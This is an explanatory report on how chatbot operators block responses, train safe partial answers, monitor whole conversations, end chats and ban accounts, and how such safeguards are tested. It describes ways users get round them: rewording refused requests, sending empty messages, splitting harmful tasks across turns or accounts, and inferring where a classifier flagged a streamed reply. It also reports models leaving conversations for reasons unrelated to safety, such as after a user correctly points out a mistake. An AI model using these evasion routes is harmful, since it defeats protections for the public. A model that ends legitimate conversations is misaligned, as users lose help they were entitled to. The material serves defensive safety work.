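As with tokens, assuming that flags on separate requests are independent is close to the worst case. An agent usually sends its whole history with each request, so a file that triggers a flag on one request will probably trigger another on the next, and the blocks will mostly affect people who work on sensitive subjects.

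The operator can also make each block less disruptive. If the agent saves its work after every step, a block loses one step instead of, on average, half the run. The agent could then skip that step and tell the user, or pass it to a fallback model. It should not keep rewording the request until the request gets through, because that would automate the usual way around a block.

### Training the model to give the safe part

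A classifier can only accept or reject what the model has written. OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for rejection by training the model to write an acceptable partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

OpenAI previously trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. The older model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework composition when the request sounded like an engineering exercise. It refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious, though the information requested was the same. Many questions in biology and computer security are similarly ambiguous, because a detailed answer could help an attacker even though a general one is harmless.

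*Safe-completion training* judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and learns from scores, the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate values of *s*. An informative refusal can also score well on helpfulness if it points to something useful.

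Some invented scores show what this rewards:

| Response to a question about a dangerous chemical | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation of the hazards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. An answer with a mild violation can score higher than a fully safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful. The method therefore discourages serious violations much more strongly than small ones.

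Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

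Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Models compared | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

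### Whether partial answers leak more

A flat refusal reveals almost nothing about the subject, while a partial answer always reveals something. But a model that can only comply or refuse will sometimes misjudge a request and comply fully. The total amount of information leaked depends on both how often the model fails and how much each failure reveals.

The evidence on severity favours partial answers. Yuan and colleagues graded the potential harm of each unsafe response to 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison, the experimental safe-completion model's failures also tended to be milder, although it gave slightly more unsafe responses than its counterpart in one category, malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra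 failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

These tests scored each response separately, so they are weak evidence of how much someone could learn by collecting many partial answers. Suppose a refusal-trained model fully answers one in ten differently worded versions of a dangerous question and refuses the rest, while another model always reveals a twentieth of the answer. On a single attempt, the first model reveals 10% of the answer on average and the second reveals 5%. After ten independent attempts, the first has given the full answer to 65% of attackers. The second has revealed a twentieth of the answer if its responses repeat each other, but up to half if each one adds something new.

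Partial answers work best when the model withholds the same details every time. The general facts about a poison may be in any encyclopedia, so repeating them in ten ways adds little. If the model leaves out a different detail each time, an attacker can combine the answers to recover what was withheld, as in the experiments of Glukhov and colleagues.

OpenAI has kept the approach but now combines it with firmer refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its primary measure of performance on difficult requests. A flat refusal also counts as safe on this measure, so OpenAI separately tests whether the model turns down legitimate requests. It reports that Astra did better than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on both measures. For users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, the model withholds a broader range of ambiguous material.

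The card also describes a test in which an automated attacker adjusts its strategy after each reply, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI considers Astra's hacking abilities critical and says it trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, so outright refusal is still used for the subject where a small leak could matter most.

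An operator can combine a model trained to write safe partial answers with a classifier that blocks its failures. The classifier has to recognise a good partial answer as harmless, even though it discusses a dangerous subject and may list what it leaves out. Otherwise it will block the answers that the model was trained to produce. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* could address this by listing such answers as permitted content.

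For models that already refuse reliably, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change. It steers the model during generation so that the model still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests alternatives.

### How users take refusals and partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot responses to ambiguous requests. Participants imagined either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The responses included full answers, flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, offers to discuss a related topic, and partial answers that gave general information without usable details.

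Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial answers were the next best option, lowering ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations also helped, especially with how open the system seemed. The imagined motive made little difference overall. The most important factor was whether the response matched the participant's expectations.

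However, the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was withheld. Some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice the omission. OpenAI's example of a safe completion instead starts by stating what the model won't provide. This may be less pleasant to read, but users then know to look elsewhere for the missing part, and outside testers can distinguish a limit on the answer from a gap in the model's knowledge.

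People can also give the wrong response a higher rating. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 responses. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited a lack of information, so people may react differently to ones that cite safety. If the result carries over to safety refusals, explaining them can't make up for a classifier that triggers them too often.

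Studies of real conversations have to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the kind of request that leads to one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons and normal responses won 36%, but the analysis didn't adjust for differences between the prompts.

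Kireyev's study uses the randomness in how models write to estimate how refusals affect users. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the difference in what users do next is mostly due to the refusal. In a raw comparison, users of the model Koala-13b appeared 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. Comparing nearly identical requests reduced the difference to about three points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

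Kireyev estimated precisely how refusals affected users' likelihood of continuing in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and the other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 in a group with many risky requests, so the effect depends on who the users are. The conversations came mainly from older models and from research sites that attract enthusiasts, so an operator should measure the effect on its own users.

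### Rephrasing, probing and explaining

A user who continues after a refusal may be trying again. One of the groups Kireyev examined was GPT-3.5-turbo users who made many risky requests. Of their follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 5% after the model had complied. Of all follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which made the model answer again and often produced what it had just refused. An operator who counted continued conversations as a sign of satisfaction would have misread this group.

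These were refusals by the model, which vary from one attempt to the next. A classifier gives the same verdict on the same text, but its verdict may change if the user rewords the request or the model writes a new draft. An honest user's first retry often looks the same as an attacker's. Later retries are more informative if the classifier compares them with the original request instead of judging each one separately.

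An attacker can also learn about the classifier from each block. If the service withholds the entire response, the attacker learns only whether that attempt passed, at most one bit of information. If the service streams the response and then stops, the attacker also sees roughly where the classifier flagged it. With 1,000 possible stopping points, this could reveal up to about ten bits (log₂ 1000). A hold-back buffer makes the position less precise but doesn't hide it completely. Checking the finished response before displaying it hides the position, but users wait longer.

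Explanations tell attackers more, but they also help honest users. The best evidence of that benefit comes from human moderation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to the abstract, removal explanations often taught users community norms. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators may have explained more to people who seemed willing to learn, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

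In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, which suggests why explanations might work. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) links seeing an explanation given to another user to more posting afterwards. A private chatbot conversation has no onlookers, so an operator would have to publish examples of blocked requests to get a similar effect.

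A chatbot can explain a block by naming the subject, such as biology or hacking, without pointing to the sentence that triggered it. This is enough for a nurse to add context or use another source, and it tells an attacker little that wasn't obvious from the request. But the measure that showed success on Reddit is ambiguous here, because users who trigger fewer blocks after an explanation may be making more acceptable requests or may have learned to word the same request so that the classifier misses it. To find out which, the operator has to check a sample of later responses for harm.

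## Ending the conversation or restricting the account

After a block, the user can try again. An operator who wants to prevent that has to end the conversation or restrict the account. Both actions affect far more than the flagged text, since a ban can cut someone off from work unrelated to that text. The operator needs evidence from more than one response to justify either action.

### What only the whole conversation shows

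A user who keeps rewording a refused request may be an attacker, but honest users persist too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) presents a benchmark of conversations in which a user asks a harmless question that sounds dangerous, then clarifies what they meant. It tests whether the model becomes more useful after the clarification than it does when the user only pushes back. An operator who counted every message after a refusal as persistence would also penalise users who explain what they meant.

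A conversation can also add up to something that no single reply contains, as with a mosaic prompt. In the standing instructions published as *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells one of its current models to judge its cumulative output on weapons. If the pieces amount to a design or an attack plan, the model should stop, even if each step seemed small and it had already helped with earlier ones.

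Slow drift is the hardest to detect because each message is only weak evidence. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is heading towards harm, and each message is 1.5 times as likely to occur in such a conversation as in a harmless one. A single message raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.15%, which no operator would act on. After 20 messages, the odds are

(1 / 999) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3.3

or a probability of about 77%. This assumes that every message is independent evidence. A novelist at work on a crime story might send 20 suspicious messages for one innocent reason, and the monitor would be far too confident.

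### Monitors that read the conversation

The simplest monitor is an existing safety classifier that receives the whole conversation instead of the latest message. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested this on harmful computer tasks split into steps that look harmless one at a time. The classifiers read the instructions but not what the agent did with them:

| Instructions the classifier read | Harmful tasks flagged, Llama Guard 3 | Harmful tasks flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B |
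|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| First two steps | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| First three steps | 22.0% | 10.3% |
| All steps | 27.0% | 16.2% |

More context helped, but the better classifier still missed almost three-quarters of the tasks. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard performed about equally, which suggests that the training data was the problem. These classifiers had learned to recognise harmful text, and a split task may not contain any.

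Researchers have therefore built monitors for whole conversations. The one in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) estimates after each turn *t* how likely the conversation so far is to be a jailbreak:

*p*ₜ = Pr(jailbreak | turns 1 to *t*)

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that needs no training. It checks whether the user has set up a role-play, whether the topic has become more sensitive, and whether earlier turns look like steps towards a harmful goal. It also checks the model's responses, since a partly helpful answer can be a sign that the conversation is shifting. It raises a flag when its estimate of the risk reaches a threshold.

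Whether a flag is correct depends on the dataset's labels, since some datasets count any attempted jailbreak as positive and others only successful ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes labelling intent and content separately over the full conversation. A consumer chatbot might act only on harmful content, while a company could log an employee's repeated harassment attempts even if the model refused them all. Intent matters more for a ban than for a block, because the operator is judging the person.

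The best results may come from narrow settings. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports high recall and very few false positives for a monitor that looks for hateful stories told through a series of harmless-looking images. In live traffic, where harmful conversations may be rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 conversations it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. An operator who ended every flagged conversation would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

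Such a monitor can still be useful if its flags lead to a milder intervention. TrajSafe, the monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), reads the dialogue and sends the assistant advice before each reply. It can choose not to intervene, have the assistant ask what the user wants, change what the reply covers, steer towards another goal, or tell the assistant to refuse. A false positive may then lead to no more than an extra question for the user.

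Rereading a conversation after every turn is as wasteful as rereading a response at every check. Over 40 turns of 300 tokens each, a monitor that does this reads 246,000 tokens, or 54,000 if it checks only every fifth turn. A monitor that stores its internal state avoids the rereading, but the operator has to keep that state in memory while the user is away.

Users can evade all these monitors by making their requests harder to connect, for instance by spreading them over several chats or accounts or mixing them with unrelated material. Monitoring that groups related conversations counters this, but it requires the operator to store and compare what people write in separate chats, which considerably reduces everyone else's privacy.

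### Turn limits

A cap on conversation length needs no detector. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and a reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

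If a message means one side's contribution, 50 messages are 25 turns, so a cap of 25 turns would have affected only about 1% of conversations. The cap of five also ended many conversations far shorter than the length Microsoft was worried about. Users asked for longer chats, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reports that Microsoft raised the limit to six and then eight within a few weeks.

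A turn limit is easy for outsiders to measure and hard to dispute, since it treats everyone alike. It also prevents slow drift fairly well, because the model starts afresh in each new session. But it doesn't stop a dangerous answer in the first turn, and a user can continue a split request in the next session by pasting in the earlier answers.

### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) says the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wanted an easy precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations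 in simulations when it could.

Anthropic lets the model end a chat only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. It tells the model not to end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Users can still open a new chat or edit an earlier message. Anthropic allowed editing so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them. Leaving these options open makes sense for a welfare measure, which only has to stop one unpleasant exchange, but it makes ending the chat a weak barrier to someone seeking dangerous information.

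The feature was also hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that when a reporter tried, the model kept chatting.

It is harder to establish which models can end conversations now. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) said that "some Claude models" could do so with abusive users on Claude.ai. The published instructions for Claude Fable 5 told the model to give a single warning first. In September, Willison noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the instructions for Fable 5.1 no longer included this passage. When he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending chats and attributed them to instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The November 2026 instructions for Opus 5 don't mention the ability either. It probably still exists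 in the consumer apps, at least for some models, but the most recent evidence is a model's description of its own instructions.

Not all of Anthropic's products let the model end a conversation. *Section 5*, a set of third-party notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the lack of this ability in the programming tool Claude Code among the concerns that the model raised in interviews. In that card, Anthropic recommended making the ability available wherever the model is deployed. Yet when interviewers asked the model directly, it mostly said it would rather try to help abusive users than end the conversation.

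### When models leave

A model that can end a conversation may do so for reasons other than the operator's. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a tool, a phrase they could write, and an inserted question asking whether they wanted to leave. Three open models then answered the user messages from real conversations between people and other chatbots.

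The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think these rates are overestimates. Models left more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, which could inflate the rates up to fourfold, and 22% of exits under the inserted question were errors. Their corrected estimate is 0.06% to 7%. Even at the low end, models would leave 6,000 conversations a day on a service that handles ten million conversations daily.

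The models left conversations because of abuse and harmful requests, but also because of disgusting topics, role-play, and users who pretended to be the assistant. One model sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out a mistake. An operator would count most of these exits as false positives. Letting a model leave for the sake of its welfare doesn't require the user to have done anything wrong, so welfare could justify some exits that safety could not.

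On a set of 1,630 test prompts, a model's refusal rate didn't predict how often it left the conversation. Jailbreaks made two small Qwen models refuse less often and leave more often. In up to 34% of cases, a jailbroken model would have complied with the request but left when it had the option, compared with 0% to 2% without the jailbreak.

This suggests that an exit could catch some attacks that get past a model's refusals, but the 34% is an approximation. When a model leaves immediately, it gives no answer to classify as compliance or refusal. For the tool and the phrase, Ensign and colleagues therefore multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing in a separate run. If a model refuses half the time and leaves half the time, the product is 25%, but the true figure is zero if it leaves exactly when it would have refused.

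### Blocks that spread by accident

Blocking one response can unintentionally end a conversation, because a refused turn left in the history can trigger the classifier again with every new message. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns developers that attempts to continue without a reset "will result in continued refusals".

Suppose a safety filter wrongly flags the thirtieth message in a pharmacist's conversation. If the software keeps that message in the history, later requests may fail, even one to fix a typo. The interface doesn't explain why, so the pharmacist won't know unless the developer adds an explanation.

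After a refusal, Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history. Copying this code makes the conversation usable again but throws away the 29 earlier messages, which may be the worse mistake. Removing only the refused turn is usually better. If the next request fails too, the trigger may be further back, such as in an uploaded file, and the software can remove earlier turns one by one.

Repeated refusals also distort the operator's records. If the pharmacist tries five more times, the log will contain six refusals with one cause. A rule that restricts accounts after several refusals would treat this as persistence, so the operator should count distinct flagged messages instead.

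Some refusals are meant to carry over to later requests. Under its instructions, Opus 5 must treat every later request in a conversation with extreme caution once it has refused one for child safety reasons. After Fable 5.1 refuses a request for song lyrics, it also declines narrower or reworded versions. A persistent refusal is a useful middle course between blocking one response and ending the conversation, because the user can still talk about other things. It also handles gradual rewording better than judging each message separately would.

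### Users in distress

With a user in distress, ending the chat may stop a model that has begun to make things worse, or it may cut the person off when they most need a reply. How strong the case for ending it is depends partly on how well the model handles long conversations. Anthropic has measured how often two of its models responded appropriately on the subject of suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
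|---|---|---|
| One message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% |

The second test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids refusing too much, so conversation length is not the only cause of the gap between the first two rows. Still, a safeguard tested only on single messages would have looked nearly perfect with Opus 4.1. The newer model's results weaken the case for ending conversations, although a 14% failure rate is high when the subject is suicide.

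The third test shows that drift sustains itself because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of the conversations it took over, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't chosen the conversations for needing correction, so many of those where the model didn't change course may not be failures. But where a model has been encouraging a delusion, starting a new conversation would remove the replies it tends to stay consistent with. An operator could try to get this benefit without blocking the user by keeping the user's messages in the context and removing the model's encouragement.

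People disagree about whether a chatbot should end a conversation. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI. They object in their complaint that ChatGPT did not end the session after he described a suicide attempt, and they ask the court to require automatic termination when a conversation turns to methods of self-harm. By contrast, Anthropic's rule for Claude is to keep the conversation open when someone may be at imminent risk. Ensign and colleagues cite research on robots that discusses the emotional impact of an unwanted exit.

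Nobody seems to have compared outcomes for distressed users when a chatbot ends the conversation and when it continues, and such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically. The disagreement is over what the model would do if it didn't end the chat. If it would discuss suicide methods, ending the chat is safer. If it can refuse to discuss them and keep talking while directing the person to human help, ending the chat removes the help and adds little protection. An abrupt ending also teaches the user not to mention suicide next time, which would deprive the safeguard of its main signal.

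Companies have mostly kept the conversation going and changed what happens in it. On Claude.ai, a classifier checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, and when it flags them, a banner shows helplines for the user's country. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that handle them better. This is a fallback to a model whose advantage is how it responds. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, a milder form of Bing's turn limit.

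OpenAI used a similar idea for people who may harm others. On November 16, 2026, it announced interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents them as part of its work against the sexual exploitation of children, so they don't cover distressed users in general. But they show that an operator can firmly block a request and still direct the person to help. A block alone gives someone worried about their own behaviour no reason to seek treatment.

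California and New York also require operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In California, where the law has been in force since January 2026, the referral is part of a protocol that operators must maintain against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Neither law requires operators to end the conversation.

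A provider can also alert someone else, such as a parent, but this depends on the same detectors. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested the parental notifications that OpenAI had promised for dangerous chats. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. Parents who rely on alerts may watch less closely, so a missed alert can be worse than having no alert system.

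### Banning the account

An account ban prevents the person from starting a new chat, at least until they open another account. A ban can also be based on who the user is. Claude.ai is for adults only, and Anthropic disables accounts after a review confirms that they belong to minors.

The operator can start with a measure short of a ban. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren and Seren, personal-growth apps built on Claude, in which the model can block a user for a period it sets. Permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the terms. A temporary block interrupts an angry exchange and, if mistaken, harms the user less than a permanent one.

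Many operators would rather count violations than ban someone for one flag, but the count should reset periodically. A person who sends ten harmless requests a day to a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would receive an average of 1.8 false flags a year. If the errors are independent and three flags lead to a ban, about 28% of such users would lose their accounts within a year. If the count resets every 30 days, the chance of a wrongful ban in any one period is about 0.05%. People who work on sensitive subjects would be wrongly banned more often because their false positives cluster. Operators should therefore have a person read the flagged conversations before banning anyone.

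Banning a dangerous person doesn't make them less dangerous, and the operator can no longer see what they do next. In July 2026, OpenAI said it would notify parents if it banned a linked teenager's account for violating its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off of ChatGPT*). The notice at least lets someone who knows the teenager respond. But it also makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because the parent hears a false accusation.

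Appeals can correct such mistakes, but successful appeals are a poor measure of how often they occur. Suppose an operator bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly banned users appeal, and so do 5% of the others. Even if reviewers decide all 725 appeals correctly, they restore only 250 accounts. An outsider who divided reversals by bans would estimate an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. The operator could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those nobody contested.

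To appeal effectively, a banned user also needs to know the reason for the ban and have access to the conversation in question. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons for suspending an account and to handle complaints without relying solely on automation. The Act was written for services that host users' posts, and a private chat with a model doesn't fit that description well, but chatbot operators could adopt the same standard voluntarily. They could also let banned users export their files and past conversations, which would remove much of the harm of a mistaken ban without restoring access to the model.

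### What happens after removal

The best evidence on the effects of removal comes from social media. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 closure of two forums devoted to hatred of fat people and of Black people. It compared the forums' users with similar users elsewhere on the site. More of the forums' users than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

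These results cover only Reddit, so they don't show what the departed users did elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) tracked two other communities that moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but users who moved from one of them, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) found that people banned from Twitter or Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, a smaller network, though they could reach fewer people there.

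Much of the benefit in these studies came from breaking up an audience. A hateful post does less damage when fewer people see it, and a community is hard to move because its members have to agree on where to go. A chatbot user doesn't need an audience, so someone who wants dangerous instructions can switch to another company's model the same day, or run an open one that no operator can monitor. The ban then helps only to the extent that the alternatives are less capable or have stronger safeguards.

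The fall in hate speech among users who stayed on Reddit may not carry over to chatbots either. Those users had moved to forums with different members, moderators and customs, whereas a person who returns to a chatbot with a new account finds the same model and no community. Companion chatbots are probably the closest parallel, because their users may be attached to a particular character and its memory of past conversations. Losing these could deter someone from breaking the rules, but it could also hurt a lonely user badly. The studies of Reddit and Gab did not measure how people felt, only what they posted.

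## Testing the safeguard and measuring the guarded model

To judge any of these actions, a tester needs to know what the model would have written without the safeguard. The operator can find out by turning the safeguard off, but outsiders usually can't. In June 2026, this made it hard for several testing organisations to determine how capable Claude Fable 5 was.

### A reference without the safeguard

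A test starts with a fixed set of prompts, including ordinary requests, harmful ones, and harmless ones that look dangerous. The operator turns the safeguard off, has the model answer every prompt, and saves the responses. To test redaction or blocking, the operator can then run the safeguard on the saved responses, so any difference between the two versions comes from the safeguard.

Steering, regeneration and fallback produce new text, and two runs of the same model differ by chance even without a safeguard. So for these actions, the operator should generate several responses to each prompt with and without the safeguard and compare the averages. Testing session termination requires whole conversations, with a person or another model playing the user, because most of what is lost is the answers the user would have received if the conversation had continued.

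Outside testers need the operator's help to get such a reference, and there is a precedent. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest access any outside evaluator had to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to a preview version with its safety filters disabled. The longest access lasted between three and five weeks.

### What to record

For each response, the tester should save the original and delivered text, the classifier's score, the position of the flag, the action taken, the model that answered and the date. Without this record, a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its testing software, Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model attempted and failed. Testers can have Inspect report an error instead, but they also have to tell it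 to continue after errors, because by default the first one stops the whole test.

The software around the model also affects the refusal rate. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused request three times by default, and another doesn't retry at all, so the same model could appear to refuse more tasks with one agent than with the other.

The sources also disagree about whether the record includes the reason the first model declined. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's interface doesn't report the reason if a fallback model then answers, but Anthropic lists it as part of the marker at the point where the fallback model takes over. Testers should therefore save the raw response as well as their software's summary of it.

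### A judge other than the classifier

If a classifier is used to score its own results, its misses count as successes. C-SafeGen's risk scores had this weakness. Some leaks can be detected without a model. For example, a tester can check whether a private phone number got through by searching the delivered text for the digits.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) use such checks wherever they can to test long professional tasks. They score about 93% of their published task types with fixed code. They avoid model judges because a new version of the judge could change the rankings, and because a vague question such as "does this look right?" doesn't separate correct results from nearly correct ones. Anyone can also rerun fixed code on saved results at no cost. When the researchers need a model judge, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions and combine the answers with code.

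A leakage test can work the same way. For a question about a poison, the tester can list the facts that the safeguard should withhold and check the answer for each one, instead of asking a model whether the answer is dangerous. This also catches partial leaks, such as a redacted procedure that still names the main ingredient. To measure lost usefulness, the tester can list what a good answer to a harmless prompt should contain, or run the code that the model wrote. People should check a sample of the verdicts. Fixed prompts don't adapt to the safeguard, so the test also needs attackers who do, like the paid outsiders who attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

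### Running the safeguard before it acts

The next step is to run the safeguard on live traffic without letting it change anything, as Anthropic did with its probe. Reviewers read flagged responses to find false positives and unflagged ones to find misses. Misses are much harder to find. If two of 972 unflagged responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain neither about 80% of the time. Reviewers can read more of the responses that scored just below the threshold, but they still need a random sample to find harmful responses that the classifier rated completely safe.

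A silent run can't show how users will react once the safeguard starts to act. Some will reword their requests and others will leave. To measure this, the operator can turn the safeguard on for a small random group of users and compare their complaints, their retries and the harmful responses they later receive with everyone else's. The operator should randomize by user rather than by request, because otherwise a blocked user's second attempt might be handled without the safeguard.

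Finally, the operator should report flag rates per response and per conversation. Suppose 1,000 responses come from 100 conversations of ten responses each, and the detector flags 28 responses. That is 2.8% of responses, but between 3% and 28% of conversations, depending on how many flags fall in the same conversation.

### A worked example

Of these 1,000 responses, 20 are harmful. The detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Each response has ten sentences. In the harmful responses, five sentences are harmful, close to the share in FineHarm. The safeguard checks every response before display.

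The results also depend on how well each action works after a flag. The following assumptions are invented, and a real test would replace them with measurements:

- Redaction cuts five sentences from each flagged response. In three of the 18 harmful ones, it leaves one harmful sentence and cuts a harmless one instead.
- Steering applies only to flagged responses and makes 12 of the 18 harmful ones safe.
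- Regeneration allows one new draft. For the 18 harmful responses, ten new drafts are harmless and pass, and the detector catches seven of the other eight. For the ten harmless responses, it flags four of the new drafts.
- The fallback model writes a harmful answer to three of the 18 harmful requests.
- For session termination, each flag falls in a different conversation, and the ten harmless conversations would each have continued for five more answers.

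| Action | Responses that leak | Harmless text lost | What the log lets an outsider recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | None | Everything the model wrote |
| Span redaction | 2 in full, 3 in part | 53 sentences | The position of each cut and, with typed placeholders, the kind of content removed |
| Decoding-time steering | 8 | No gaps, but 10 harmless answers altered | Nothing, unless the operator reports which responses it steered |
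| Regeneration | 3 | 75 sentences | The 11 final blocks, but not the 17 drafts that the system replaced |
| Fallback | 5, including 3 from the second model | No gaps, but 10 harmless requests answered by a weaker model | All 28 switches, the reasons and the model that answered |
| Whole-response block | 2 | 190 sentences | All 28 blocks and perhaps their categories, but not the text |
| Session termination | 2 | 690 sentences | All 28 endings, but not what users would have asked next |

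The detector missed two responses, which leak whichever action the safeguard takes, so only a better detector can stop them. Blocking loses 190 harmless sentences, 100 from false positives and 90 from responses that were harmful, so counting only false positives would miss almost half the loss.

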